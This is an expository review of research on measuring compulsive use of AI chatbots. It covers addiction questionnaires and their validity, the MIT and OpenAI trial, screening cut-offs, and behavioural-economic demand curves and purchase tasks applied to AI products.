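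Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026) introduced the **Generative AI Addiction Scale** in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* They drafted 36 items and removed 12 after review by a panel of eight experts. They removed six more after an exploratory analysis of answers from 429 students, then tested the remaining 18 on another 490. The scale usefully has a separate group of items on loss of control and harm. But it also has a group on relying heavily on AI for mental work, and a student could score highly on it because of an ordinary study habit.

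People can score high on any of these questionnaires without being impaired. The Yale Food Addiction Scale, which Ashley Gearhardt and colleagues first published in 2009, is stricter. Its second version has 35 questions covering the 11 DSM-5 symptoms of substance use disorders, with food in place of the drug. A positive result requires at least two symptoms plus clinically significant impairment or distress. Someone who craves chocolate and eats more of it than planned would not qualify if this caused neither. Food addiction is not a DSM-5 diagnosis either, and people can misjudge the cause of their distress, but the rule stops a strong appetite from counting as an addiction by itself. A chatbot scale could adopt the same rule without adding questions about the product's appeal.

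### What surveys have found

Estimates of how common problem use is vary widely. Vasiliu reports a study of Chinese adolescents by Huang and colleagues that classified 17.1% as dependent on AI at first and 24.2% a semester later. In a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, the figure was 32.7%. Wang and colleagues identified 7.2% of their pupils as a high-scoring group. The studies used different questions and thresholds, so we can't use these figures to tell whether compulsive use is more common in one country than another. Wang and colleagues also note that nobody had formally validated the threshold behind the two adolescent estimates.

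In Wang's survey, people with higher scores also tended to report more symptoms of depression, anxiety and insomnia, and more short-video addiction, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.41. A correlation of 0.4 means that differences in one score account for about 16% of the differences in the other. These correlations are some evidence that the scale measures more than enthusiasm, but they do not show that AI caused the symptoms.

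Huang and colleagues surveyed adolescents twice, which gives some evidence about whether distress or AI dependence came first. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Using AI to escape bad feelings or replace company partly explained the link, but using it to get things done did not. This suggests that distress can lead some young people to rely on AI. The product might still cause harm by making it harder for a distressed user to stop.

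Isbulan and colleagues found that students who used generative AI every day scored higher on all four factors than those who used it less often. Scores did not differ significantly between men and women or between users of free and paid versions. The result for daily users is hard to interpret because compulsive users and students with a lot of coursework would both use AI often.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

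Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, ran a randomised trial that went beyond these surveys. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and assigned each person to one of nine groups. The groups combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation:

- **Version:** text only, a formal and neutral voice, or an engaging voice that expressed feelings and reflected the user's emotions.
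- **Conversation:** any topic, a set personal topic such as what the person was grateful for, or a set non-personal topic such as how history shaped technology.

The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed data from the 981 who completed the study, each of whom received $100. They measured problematic use with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. For emotional dependence, they adapted five items from a scale of dependence on other people, including one on whether losing access to the chatbot would be unbearable. Both measures ran from 1 to 5.

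People could talk for longer than five minutes, but most did not. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from about 1 minute to nearly 28. The table gives the average for each condition.

| Condition | Minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 |
| Set non-personal topic | 4.92 |
| Set personal topic | 5.12 |
| Any topic | 6.02 |

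People spent 1.81 minutes a day longer with the engaging voice than with text, or about 42% more. The difference between the two voices was only 0.6 minutes, but that comparison is more reliable because the researchers had to estimate time spent on text conversations from the messages. The extra time was voluntary, but the researchers did not ask participants how long they had meant to stay, so the trial cannot show whether any of it was unintended.

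The researchers next compared end-of-trial scores, holding daily use constant. People who had the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence than those who had text, and people who had the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower. On problematic use, the differences were 0.04 and 0.03 points. These differences are very small on a five-point scale, but they contradict the expectation that a more human-sounding product would create more dependence.

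The advantage of voice disappeared among heavier users. As daily time rose, problematic use rose more steeply with the neutral voice than with text. At average levels of use, people who discussed personal topics scored slightly lower on both measures than people who could discuss anything. Among heavier users, non-personal topics were associated with greater emotional dependence. Testers should therefore not assume that an assistant product is safe just because people use it for practical matters.

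However, the version affected how long people talked, and longer use went with worse scores. If an engaging voice increases dependence by keeping people talking, holding time constant removes that part of its effect. It may also mean comparing different kinds of people, because someone who spends ten minutes a day with a less compelling version may be unusually keen on chatbots. The simplest test of a product compares everyone assigned to each version, regardless of how much they used it.

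The trial's clearest association was between more time spent using the chatbot and worse outcomes. People whose daily use was one standard deviation higher ended with emotional dependence scores 0.10 points higher and problematic use scores 0.04 points higher, after adjustment for their earlier scores. They also reported more loneliness and less contact with other people. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the minimum, so heavy use may have increased dependence, or people who were becoming dependent may have used it more.

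Three other features limit what the trial can show about compulsive use. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial could not measure the effect of having one. Dependence and problematic use were first measured after a week with the chatbot, so any earlier change would have been missed. At that point, the average problematic use score was only 1.20, which means most people disagreed strongly with nearly every item. A brief daily task in a paid study may be too little exposure for compulsive use to develop.

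### ChatGPT users and forum posts

OpenAI also studied existing ChatGPT users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional signals in more than three million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. Users chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the study is more realistic than the trial but provides weaker evidence of causation.

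*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of addiction in 318 Reddit posts about the companion product Character.AI by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The posts described conflict, withdrawal, tolerance, relapse and mood regulation, all of which appear in Griffiths's components model. Some teenagers reported losing sleep, falling behind at school or drifting away from friends.

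Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described addictive use. They identified three types: escapist role-play, attachment to a companion, and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people keep asking questions to get more information. A scale that measures only emotional attachment would miss the last type, which could affect users of assistant products.

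Posts like these can help a tester write better questions because they contain users' own accounts of what went wrong. But they cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is among users, because researchers selected many of them for describing heavy reliance or addiction.

### Whether the scores measure compulsive use

Researchers do not agree on how many things these scales measure. Wang and colleagues settled on one factor, Yankouskaya and colleagues on two, and Isbulan and colleagues on four. Isbulan and colleagues also describe another four-factor scale, for conversational AI, which measures uncontrollability, withdrawal, mood modification and negative impact. The two four-factor scales share only one factor name, mood modification.

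Some disagreement is inevitable because factor analysis can group only the questions that researchers ask. The names researchers give to factors can also mislead. Dagnino and colleagues found that a factor called "functional dependence" mostly reflected trust in the model's answers. Another scale combined difficulty stopping with the feeling that ChatGPT was like an intimate friend, so the same total could reflect loss of control, affection or both.

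The Turkish version of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale is reliable, but its structure is not well supported. Tiring and İslamoğlu reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91 and concluded that the scale was valid. However, their single-factor model had a root mean square error of approximation, a measure of how far a model departs from the data, of 0.178. Wang and colleagues treat 0.08 as the upper limit for an acceptable fit. Tiring and İslamoğlu also used the same 301 adults for both factor analyses, so they did not test the structure on new people. About a third of those adults reported zero hours of ChatGPT use.

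A high score may also reflect how useful someone finds the tool. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI*, surveyed 1,869 university students in Changde, China. Students who found generative AI more useful for learning had higher dependency scores (standardised coefficient 0.30). They also reported more procrastination and less planning and monitoring of their own learning. The association might mean that useful tools encourage unhealthy reliance, or that students rely on tools that work. All the answers came from one survey, so the study cannot show which explanation is right.

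Usefulness cannot explain everything the scales detect. Vasiliu cites a study of 364 users in which emotional attachment to generative AI was associated with technology addiction, while attachment based on its practical value was not. A tester could check this directly by asking people how useful they find the product, then comparing failed attempts to cut down among those who find it equally useful.

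Most of the evidence also comes from a narrow range of people. Of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, 20 studied college or university students and 17 took place in China. Nearly all relied on surveys, most of which were given only once. Students have deadlines and assignments that AI can help with, so questions about relying on it may measure something different in them than in a retired person who talks to a companion chatbot every night.

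Questionnaire scores appear only weakly linked to recorded use. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, an increase of one standard deviation in daily time went with a rise of 0.04 points in problematic use, about a ninth of the standard deviation of those scores after the first week (0.35). Part of the reason may be that most participants used the chatbot for about the same amount of time each day. Even a strong correlation with time spent would not prove that a questionnaire is valid, because long use is not necessarily compulsive. A better check would compare answers with specific events in the logs. For example, someone who reports failing to cut down should have periods in which they planned to use the product less and did not. Answers about feeling anxious without access reflect what people remember or expect, which may differ from what happens when access stops.

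The most important missing evidence is a comparison with clinical interviews. Wang and colleagues had no independent clinical assessment to check their scale against, and Tiring and İslamoğlu compared theirs with another AI dependence questionnaire. Agreement between two questionnaires with similar questions is weak evidence that either detects a disorder.

Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on his idol, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two sisterly characters and excluded romantic themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. He might have scored high on a questionnaire, but an interview can show what the score would not have: the role of the idol and the earlier depression, and what to change.

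### The over-diagnosis critique

*Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire* (Satchell, Fido and colleagues, 2021) is a satire that shows how easily these methods can make ordinary behaviour look like an addiction. The researchers reworded items from well-known social media addiction scales to refer to spending time with friends in person, then gave the new scale to 807 people and validated it in the usual way. The scale had three factors, and its scores were fairly stable over four weeks and correlated plausibly with personality and risk-taking. Under the kind of rule that social media researchers use, 69% of the sample would count as addicted to their friends.

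The demonstration shows that a neat factor structure and stable scores are not evidence of an addiction. Wang and colleagues, who developed one of the scales, partly address this problem. They say they did not assume that AI use was equivalent to smartphone addiction, and that heavy use for legitimate work should not count as problematic just because it is frequent or long. They also found associations with depression and insomnia, which make it less likely that their scale measures only a healthy enjoyment of AI. However, a generally unhappy person might agree with more negative statements about any activity.

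Testers could turn the satire into a check by asking participants the same questions about the chatbot and about something they enjoy or need, such as seeing friends or using a calendar. If the scores are similar, the questions probably measure the value of the activity more than anything specific to the chatbot.

*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues, according to Vasiliu's summary, that studies of ChatGPT addiction have not convincingly shown impaired control, distress or functional impairment, and that researchers risk treating ordinary use as an illness amid a moral panic about new technology. Isbulan and colleagues accept that the evidence is limited but argue that researchers need good instruments now because AI is spreading quickly and there are early signs of dependence. Their argument supports developing scales for research,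 but it does not justify telling a student with a high score that they have an addiction.

Impram, Szabo and colleagues also found no established addiction to AI in their 2026 review. Vasiliu replies that unclear criteria are normal for a new phenomenon and might become clearer, as they did for other behavioural addictions. Wang and colleagues avoid the dispute by describing poorly regulated use that causes distress or disruption, without calling it an established addiction. This approach suits a product test, which does not depend on a diagnosis.

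### What a cut-off score can show

A cut-off turns a score into a yes-or-no result. To set theirs, Wang and colleagues used a statistical method to sort pupils into groups by their answers, then looked for the total score that best identified members of the high-scoring group. The result was 20.5 on a scale from 8 to 32. The groups and the totals came from the same eight answers, so a close match between them was to be expected. The researchers call the threshold exploratory and say it is not a diagnostic cut-off.

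A valid cut-off needs an independent assessment, usually a clinical interview, to establish two rates. Sensitivity is the share of true cases who score above the cut-off, and specificity is the share of everyone else who score below it. Even when both are high, most positive results can be wrong if the condition is rare. Suppose 10,000 users complete a scale with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 2% truly have the condition:

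1. There are 200 true cases and 9,800 other users.
2. The scale correctly identifies 85% of the 200, or 170 people, and misses 30.
3. It wrongly identifies 10% of the 9,800, or 980 people.
4. In total, 1,150 people screen positive, and only 170 of them, or about 15%, are true cases.

A headline based on this survey might announce that 11.5% of users were addicted, nearly six times the true rate. Improving specificity would help a great deal:

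| Specificity | False positives | Total positives | True cases among the positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 980 | 1,150 | 15% |
| 95% | 490 | 660 | 26% |
| 99% | 98 | 268 | 63% |

If researchers know both rates, they can correct the estimate with a formula:

true rate = (positive rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, (0.115 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.02, which recovers the true 2%. The correction works only if the two rates also apply to the people surveyed. Rates measured in undergraduates might not apply to users of a companion product.

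False positives also make a product's effects harder to detect. Suppose one version doubles the true rate from 2% to 4%. Among 10,000 users of that version, the scale correctly identifies 340 people and wrongly identifies 960. The positive rate rises only from 11.5% to 13%, so the doubling looks like an increase of about an eighth. A trial with the usual 80% power and two-sided 5% significance level would need about 7,500 people per group to detect that difference, compared with about 1,140 if the scale made no errors.

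For most product tests, it is therefore better to compare average scores on failed control and harm than to count people above a cut-off. If a tester needs to count cases, clinicians should interview people who screen positive and a random sample of those who screen negative. Without the second group, the tester can't estimate how many cases the questionnaire missed.

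## Demand curves for AI access

In a purchase task, people say how much of a product they would use at each of a series of rising prices. Their answers form a demand curve, which shows how use falls as the price goes up. Addiction researchers adopted the method as a quick, cheap alternative to making people work for real drugs in a laboratory, and have used it for alcohol, cigarettes, cannabis, cocaine and heroin. It could show whether a feature makes people want more of an AI product, or keep using it when it costs more.

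### The purchase task

The instructions must state exactly what people are buying and for how long. Berry and colleagues asked participants to imagine spending the next month at home as usual, with a chance to buy more of the drug dose they had received that day. They could buy as many doses as they would use in the month, but could not sell them, give them away or save them for later. Participants then said how many doses they would buy at each of 10 prices, from $0.01 to $1,000 a dose. The cigarette task in *The Influence of Episodic Future Thinking and Graphic Warning Labels* covers only 24 hours and has 13 prices, from $0.01 to $100. Its instructions also tell people to take their current finances into account.

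Suppose a tester adapts these instructions to a companion product, and one user gives the following answers for the coming week:

| Price per hour | Hours the user would buy | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | $0 |
| $1 | 8 | $8 |
| $2 | 6 | $12 |
| $5 | 3 | $15 |
| $10 | 1 | $10 |
| $20 | 0 | $0 |

Researchers summarise such answers with five indices:

- Intensity is the amount a person would use if the product were free, here 10 hours.
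- Breakpoint is the first price at which they would buy nothing, here $20. Some researchers instead report the last price at which they would buy any, here $10.
- Omax is the most they would spend at any price, here $15.
- Pmax is the price at which they would spend that amount, here $5.
- Elasticity is the percentage change in use for a one per cent change in price. Demand is inelastic while total spending rises with the price, as it does here up to $5, and elastic once spending falls.

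Some people answer carelessly. Berry and colleagues checked for people who bought over 20% more at one price than at the next lower price, or who stopped buying at one price and started again at a higher one. Anyone testing an AI product should set similar rules before seeing the data.

In all three of their experiments, people wanted more of the active drug than of the placebo when the price was very low. Demand was also related to how much people liked the dose and how much they spent on drugs in everyday life. Each experiment had only 12 to 25 participants. Berry and colleagues also describe an earlier study of people who had never taken stimulants. Those who received a single dose of amphetamine had higher intensity, breakpoint and Omax, and less elastic demand, than those who received a placebo.

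That earlier study is a good model for an AI trial. A tester could randomly assign each new user to one version of a chatbot, let them use it for four weeks, and then ask how many more hours of it they would buy. Users would then be basing their answers on experience with the product.

### The demand equation

Researchers often fit a curve to the answers so that they can compare products with a few numbers. Berry and colleagues used the exponentiated model of demand, as did Traxler, Franck and Koffarnus (2026), in *Toward a Predictive Model of Success in Contingency Management*:

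Q = Q0 × 10^(k(e^(−α × Q0 × C) − 1))

Q is the amount a person would use at price C, and Q0 is the amount they would use if it were free. The constant e is about 2.718. k sets how far use can fall, in powers of ten, so k = 2 allows it to fall to a hundredth of Q0. The most informative number is α, which describes how quickly demand becomes elastic as the price rises. A lower α means that people keep using the product at higher prices.

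Take two invented companion products, A and B. People would use either for 10 hours a week if it were free, and k is 2 for both, but α is 0.005 for A and 0.02 for B. At $5 an hour, the calculation for A is:

1. Multiply α, Q0 and the price: 0.005 × 10 × 5 = 0.25.
2. Raise e to the power of −0.25, which gives 0.779, and subtract 1 to get −0.221.
3. Multiply by k to get −0.442.
4. Raise 10 to that power, which gives 0.361, and multiply by Q0 to get 3.6 hours.

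| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Weekly hours when free | 10 | 10 |
| Weekly hours at $1 an hour | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| Weekly hours at $5 an hour | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Pmax | $5.81 | $1.45 |
| Omax | $18.20 | $4.55 |
| Essential value | 0.71 | 0.18 |

If both products were free, their usage logs would look the same. The difference appears only when using them costs something.

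Pmax is the price at which elasticity reaches −1, meaning that a one per cent price rise reduces use by one per cent. In this model, elasticity equals −k × ln(10) × x × e^(−x), where x = α × Q0 × C. With k = 2, it first reaches −1 when x is 0.2903. For product A, α × Q0 is 0.05, so Pmax is 0.2903 ÷ 0.05, or $5.81.

Essential value combines α and k into one number, which is higher when people keep using a product despite rising prices:

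essential value = 1 ÷ (100 × α × k^1.5)

Product A's essential value is 1 ÷ (100 × 0.005 × 2.828), or 0.71. *Oxytocin and orexin systems bidirectionally regulate the ability of opioid cues* (Giannotti, Mottarlini and colleagues, 2022) used essential value to compare heroin with food because it does not depend on the size of each portion.

Estimates of α are not comparable if they were made with different values of k, and k varies between datasets. Berry and colleagues calculated a k of 4.05 for cocaine, 1.86 for methamphetamine and 2.71 for alcohol. If k were 3 for product A, the same α would give an essential value of 0.38. A tester should therefore use the same k and the same unit of price for every version in a trial.

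The curve also never reaches zero. Products A and B level off at 0.1 hours a week however high the price goes, so a tester should take the breakpoint from people's actual answers. The equation also can't describe someone who wants none of the product at any price. Berry and colleagues left such people out of the analysis of α but kept them in their other analyses. An AI trial should report the number of such people as a separate result. If 30% of users rejected the plain version outright and only 10% rejected the warm one, comparing α among the rest would miss much of the difference.

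Hours are a poor unit for measuring demand for AI assistants because a better assistant may finish the same work sooner. Someone who needs five reports a week might buy five hours of a slow assistant but only one hour of a fast one, which would make the fast one appear less desirable. Drug researchers have a similar problem when doses differ in strength, so Berry and colleagues converted purchases into milligrams. Someone testing an AI assistant could ask how many tasks people would pay for, but a conversation with an AI companion has no obvious equivalent of a finished task.

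### Working for a snack or a chatbot

People can work for a reward instead of paying for it. In a common food-laboratory task, a person can press buttons at one computer to earn portions of a snack or at another to earn an alternative, such as time with a magazine. Each portion of the snack takes more presses than the last, while the number required for the alternative may stay the same. Researchers record how much work the person does for the snack before stopping or switching. This is a progressive-ratio task, and *The Acute Effects of a Dopamine D3 Receptor Preferring Agonist on Motivation* describes the cigarette purchase task as its equivalent in money.

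For an AI product, each portion could be five minutes of conversation. Suppose the first portion takes 20 button presses and each later one requires twice as many as the one before, while five minutes of a puzzle game always takes 20. A person who earns four portions of conversation and then switches to the puzzle has made 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 = 300 presses for the chatbot. Unlike a purchase task, this measures behaviour directly. But a person may stop because their fingers are tired, and five minutes may be too short for the kind of conversation people stay up late for.

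Giannotti and colleagues compared rats' demand for heroin and food by raising the number of lever presses needed for each reward in nine steps, from 1 to 1,958. When rewards required few presses, the rats took more food than heroin, so a ranking by intensity alone would have put food first. But their heroin intake fell less as the requirement rose, and heroin had a higher Pmax and a higher essential value.

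The experiment also shows how much alternatives matter. The rats had free standard food in their home cages, so they could stop working for food pellets without going hungry, but they had no other source of heroin. This may partly explain why they treated the pellets as a luxury. But Giannotti and colleagues note that in most studies where rodents must choose between a drug and a natural reward for the same amount of work, they mainly choose the natural reward.

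### Pricing a free or flat-rate product

Many people use chatbots for free or pay a fixed monthly fee, so an extra hour costs them nothing. A tester can ask them to imagine an hourly charge, but people who have never paid by the hour may find the question artificial. In practice, it is easier to make people wait, exert effort or give up pay for extra time than to charge them by the hour.

The simplest way to make access harder is to make users wait before each 10-minute block of conversation. The tester could increase the wait from nothing to 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes and so on. With a two-minute wait, an hour of use requires 12 minutes of waiting. The wait should apply to each block, not each time a person opens the app, because users could otherwise wait less by having fewer, longer sessions.

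A delay may also reduce use by giving people a moment to notice what they are doing, even if they don't mind the wait. *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 269 teenagers that tested waiting, reflection and planning separately when participants opened social media apps. An AI trial that used delays in place of prices would need a similar comparison, because someone who leaves after a five-second pause has probably reconsidered, while a person who leaves after ten minutes may simply have found the wait too long.

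Effort works the same way if users must complete a dull task, such as copying a line of random letters, to unlock each block. To test forgone pay, the tester offers money for every hour below a person's usual use, so an hour with the product costs what the person could have earned by staying away. In *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, Goodman (2026) paid people $4 an hour to use Instagram or Facebook less.

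Researchers could also estimate demand for a free chatbot that carries advertisements by varying the number of advertisements instead of a price. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026), an account of the same research, treats advertising as the main burden on social media users and finds that they respond little to the amount of it.

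*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) compares usage caps on flat-rate plans to thresholds in health insurance, where the cost of further treatment changes abruptly. Its model predicts that people will use less as they approach a cap, and that heavy users will use more in the days before their allowance resets. A tester who saw this late increase in the logs might mistake it for a binge, when users were only using up an allowance they had already paid for.

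Whatever the price, the instructions must state which substitutes are available. In *Assessing behavioural economic demand for morphine after an acute dose*, researchers asked people buying hypothetical doses of morphine to imagine that they had no other pain medicine and that their income was unchanged. For a chatbot, a tester could ask the question twice:

- "Imagine that no other AI product is available. How many hours of this one would you use next week at $2 an hour?"
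- "Imagine that a free general-purpose assistant is available. How many hours of this product would you use next week at $2 an hour?"

Someone who answers eight hours to the first question and one to the second mainly wants a chatbot, while someone who answers eight to both wants this particular one. The second question is usually better for judging a company's design choices, because features shared by every chatbot affect demand for both products.

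### How well the answers predict behaviour

Hypothetical purchases of alcohol and cigarettes correspond well to real ones. Berry and colleagues cite several comparisons that found close agreement, although one suggested that people are more sensitive to price rises when they have to pay. For cigarettes, hypothetical and real purchases were correlated, but the demand curves differed somewhat. A purchase task may therefore be more useful for ranking people or products than for predicting exactly how many hours someone would buy.

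AI testers can reduce this uncertainty by giving each participant $20 and explaining that they will charge one of the listed prices, chosen at random, for the following week. Participants would keep whatever they did not spend. This would give them a reason to answer every question honestly, and testers could check the answers against the logs.

Experience with purchase tasks also appears to have little effect on people's answers. In *(Non-) Impact of Task Experience on Behavioral Economic Decision-Making*, people who had done such tasks before gave nearly the same answers about alcohol as newcomers, with similar results for soda. This is reassuring for a trial that recruits online, where many participants may have seen such a task before. Demand also had medium-to-large associations with related measures, and these were specific to the product.

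The evidence on clinical severity is less consistent. Traxler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people with higher demand for alcohol had more severe alcohol use disorder and responded worse to treatment. Their own analysis covered 38 people whose treatment rewarded them for staying sober. The best model of who succeeded included age, anxiety and how much people preferred alcohol now to alcohol later, but not demand. Measures of demand did appear in the third- and fourth-best models. With only 38 people and 15 possible predictors, the analysis could easily have missed a real relationship.

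Several surveys have linked demand for the internet to problematic use. Acuff, MacKillop and Murphy surveyed 256 adults for *Applying behavioral economic theory to problematic Internet use* (2018) and found that demand helped to predict both problematic use and craving. When they included all their significant predictors together, demand no longer made a separate contribution, but how much people valued the future and how much enjoyment they got from other activities still did. Acuff, Pilatti and colleagues surveyed 1,406 students in six countries for *Reinforcer Pathology of Internet-Related Behaviors Among College Students* (2021) and found that internet demand was associated with harmful internet use, smartphone use and online gaming. A limitation of both surveys is that people with a lot of online work or few offline friends may have good reasons to pay more.

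Evidence on social media itself is mixed. *Social Media Outputs v2* (2025), the statistical output from a social media purchase task, compares demand with scores on three questionnaires about social media use. In a model that assumed the same relationship in all four scenarios, scores on the main addiction scale were unrelated to intensity (p = 0.69) or α (p = 0.21), although higher scores on a second questionnaire went with higher intensity (p = 0.02). In a model that let the relationship vary by scenario, higher scores on the main addiction scale went with more persistent demand in the scenario labelled "attention" (p = 0.035). Higher scores on the third questionnaire went with higher intensity in that scenario (p < 0.001), but had no clear relationship with intensity in the other three scenarios. The link between purchase tasks and questionnaires therefore seems to depend on the questionnaire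 and on the situation people imagine. The inconsistent results may reflect problems with the questionnaires as much as with the purchase task.

The most useful comparison for AI testers is between hypothetical purchases and real effort. Stinson, Prioleau and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between Responses on an Internet Purchase Task*, asked people how much internet access they would buy, then had them do a computer task to earn 30 seconds at a time with their own phones. Intensity correlated strongly with effort (r = 0.83), Omax correlated more weakly (r = 0.34), and elasticity showed no correlation. The study enrolled 52 people, but the reported statistics imply that the correlations used only 31 of them. At that sample size, the Omax correlation would narrowly miss the usual two-sided threshold for significance.

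Researchers often interpret elasticity as the sign of addiction, but here it did not predict what people did. For a digital product, how much someone would use for free may be more informative than the shape of the rest of the demand curve.

### What researchers have measured for AI

No published study appears to have used a full purchase task for chatbots. In the closest one, *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence*, 420 university students in Bogotá chose between money and one, two or four weeks of chatbot use, a method called a multiple choice procedure. The sum at which a student switches to the money indicates how much they value the access, but not how many hours they would use the chatbot at different prices.

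*Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026) surveyed 1,989 people about their interest in different uses of AI. Practical uses attracted the most interest and romance the least. Making a product free raised interest sharply, but less so for relationships. Participants also thought other people were more interested than they were, and this gap was largest for the least popular uses. Ash and colleagues attribute the gap to stigma. If they are right, a purchase task would underestimate demand for companion products, because people would be embarrassed to admit how much they wanted them. Data on real purchases or logged use would help correct for this.

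The largest body of evidence comes from *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study that surveyed 1,491 American adults in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, all of whom had used generative AI. The researchers asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for one sum chosen at random from seven, ranging from $1 to $500.

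| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value of a month's access | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value of a month's access | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Estimated total benefit to US users, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The paper's text also gives the 2025 median as $2.27, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The gap between the mean and the median is much larger than any change over time. Half of users would give up every chatbot for a month for about $11, but 12% refused even $500.

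Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the total benefit of generative AI reached $183 billion a year in July 2026. But the value per person had fallen slightly since March, and the growth in the total came from new users. If AI tools were becoming harder to give up, the value per person would probably have kept rising. However, new users who value AI less could have lowered the average, so existing users may still have become more attached to it.

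### Estimating elasticity from the Stanford survey

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not report an elasticity, but their published figures are enough to calculate one. They fitted a logit curve, which can be written as:

share keeping access = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ m)^b)

Here p is the payment offered, m is the median value and b is the slope. The median for March 2026 is $11.48. The mean is the area under the curve between $0 and $500, and a slope of about 0.41 gives the published $124.50. The rest of the calculation is short:

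1. At $10, (10 ÷ 11.48)^0.41 is 0.94, so the share keeping access is 1 ÷ 1.94, or about 51%.
2. At $100, (100 ÷ 11.48)^0.41 is 2.43, so the share is 1 ÷ 3.43, or about 29%.
3. Elasticity is −b × (1 − share). This gives −0.41 × 0.49 = −0.20 at $10 and −0.41 × 0.71 = −0.29 at $100.

At the estimated slope of 0.41, a 10% increase in a $100 offer would persuade only about 3% of the people who had been holding out. The paper's appendix supports this slope, because it reports an average effect of 0.087 for the logarithm of price and a slope of 0.41 predicts 0.085 across the seven offers. The curve fits less well at high offers. It predicts that 18% would refuse $500, but only 12% did, so demand is probably more elastic at high payments than the calculation suggests.

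These apparently low elasticities are not comparable with those from a purchase task. A purchase task measures how many hours each person would use at different prices, whereas the Stanford survey made each person a single offer to give up access completely and measured how many would accept. The resulting curve depends largely on how much people differ in the value they place on access. Suppose half of all users would give up chatbots for $5 and the other half would want $400. For offers between $10 and $100, the share keeping access would stay at 50%, so the elasticity would be zero. Yet all of them might cut their hours sharply if each hour cost a dollar.

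The survey also asked about giving up all AI tools together, which removes the closest substitutes. A person who would want $200 to give up every chatbot might switch from ChatGPT to Gemini for almost nothing. The value people placed on access did not differ significantly between users of different products, nor did it depend on how many products a person used. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether any one product's design keeps people using it.

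People often want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. According to the World Happiness Report (2026), people would pay far less to use social media than they would demand to stop. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the higher figure is the right measure of benefit for something people already have. But their $124.50 is not directly comparable with the Omax from a purchase task, because it measures what people would demand to give something up, while Omax measures the most they would spend to get it.

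### Why inelastic demand does not prove compulsion

Addiction researchers have good reason to study inelastic demand, because a drug strongly influences the behaviour of someone who keeps buying it as it takes up more of their income. But inelastic demand is only part of their account of addiction. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* describes "reinforcer pathology", in which people overconsume a drug or food because their demand barely responds to rising cost and they steeply prefer immediate over delayed rewards. A purchase task measures how demand responds to cost, but not the preference for immediate rewards.

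Demand is also inelastic for things that people need. Someone with type 1 diabetes will buy almost the same amount of insulin at any price they can afford, and nobody would call this compulsive. A programmer who earns $60 an hour and saves two hours a day with an AI assistant would be sensible to keep paying for it at $50 a day. The programmer's answers on a purchase task might look much like those of someone who cannot stop talking to an AI companion at night.

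Use of AI by businesses and software developers supports this argument. Anthropic (2025) studied how customers use its model, Claude, through a programming interface built into their own software. Among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 1% more had 0.29% less use. The analysis, which Anthropic calls preliminary, compares different tasks instead of changing the price of one. Still, demand was inelastic in a setting where much of the use comes from software, most likely because the work was worth more than it cost.

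The Stanford survey also suggests that people value access because AI is useful to them. The median value regular users put on access was about $37 a month higher than for infrequent users, and people who used AI for work valued it about $9 more than those who did not. Using AI for technical help was more strongly associated with refusing the payment than using it for "self-expression", a category that included chitchat, relationships and role-play. But frequent users might have a habit as well as a need. Also, only about a fifth of the sample used AI for self-expression, so these averages mostly describe other kinds of use.

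A tester can try to separate need from compulsion by asking two questions at each price: how many hours people expect to use, and how many they would want themselves to use. Suppose the answers for free access and for $5 an hour are as follows:

| User | Expected hours when free | Wanted hours when free | Expected hours at $5 | Wanted hours at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer using an assistant | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
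| Companion user | 10 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

Both users have the same demand curve, but the companion user expects to use the product six hours a week more than they want to when it is free, and five hours more when it costs $5. This gap is closer to the definition of compulsive use than any of the five indices. However, it relies on people's predictions, and they may misjudge how much they will use the product or say they want to use it less because that sounds responsible.

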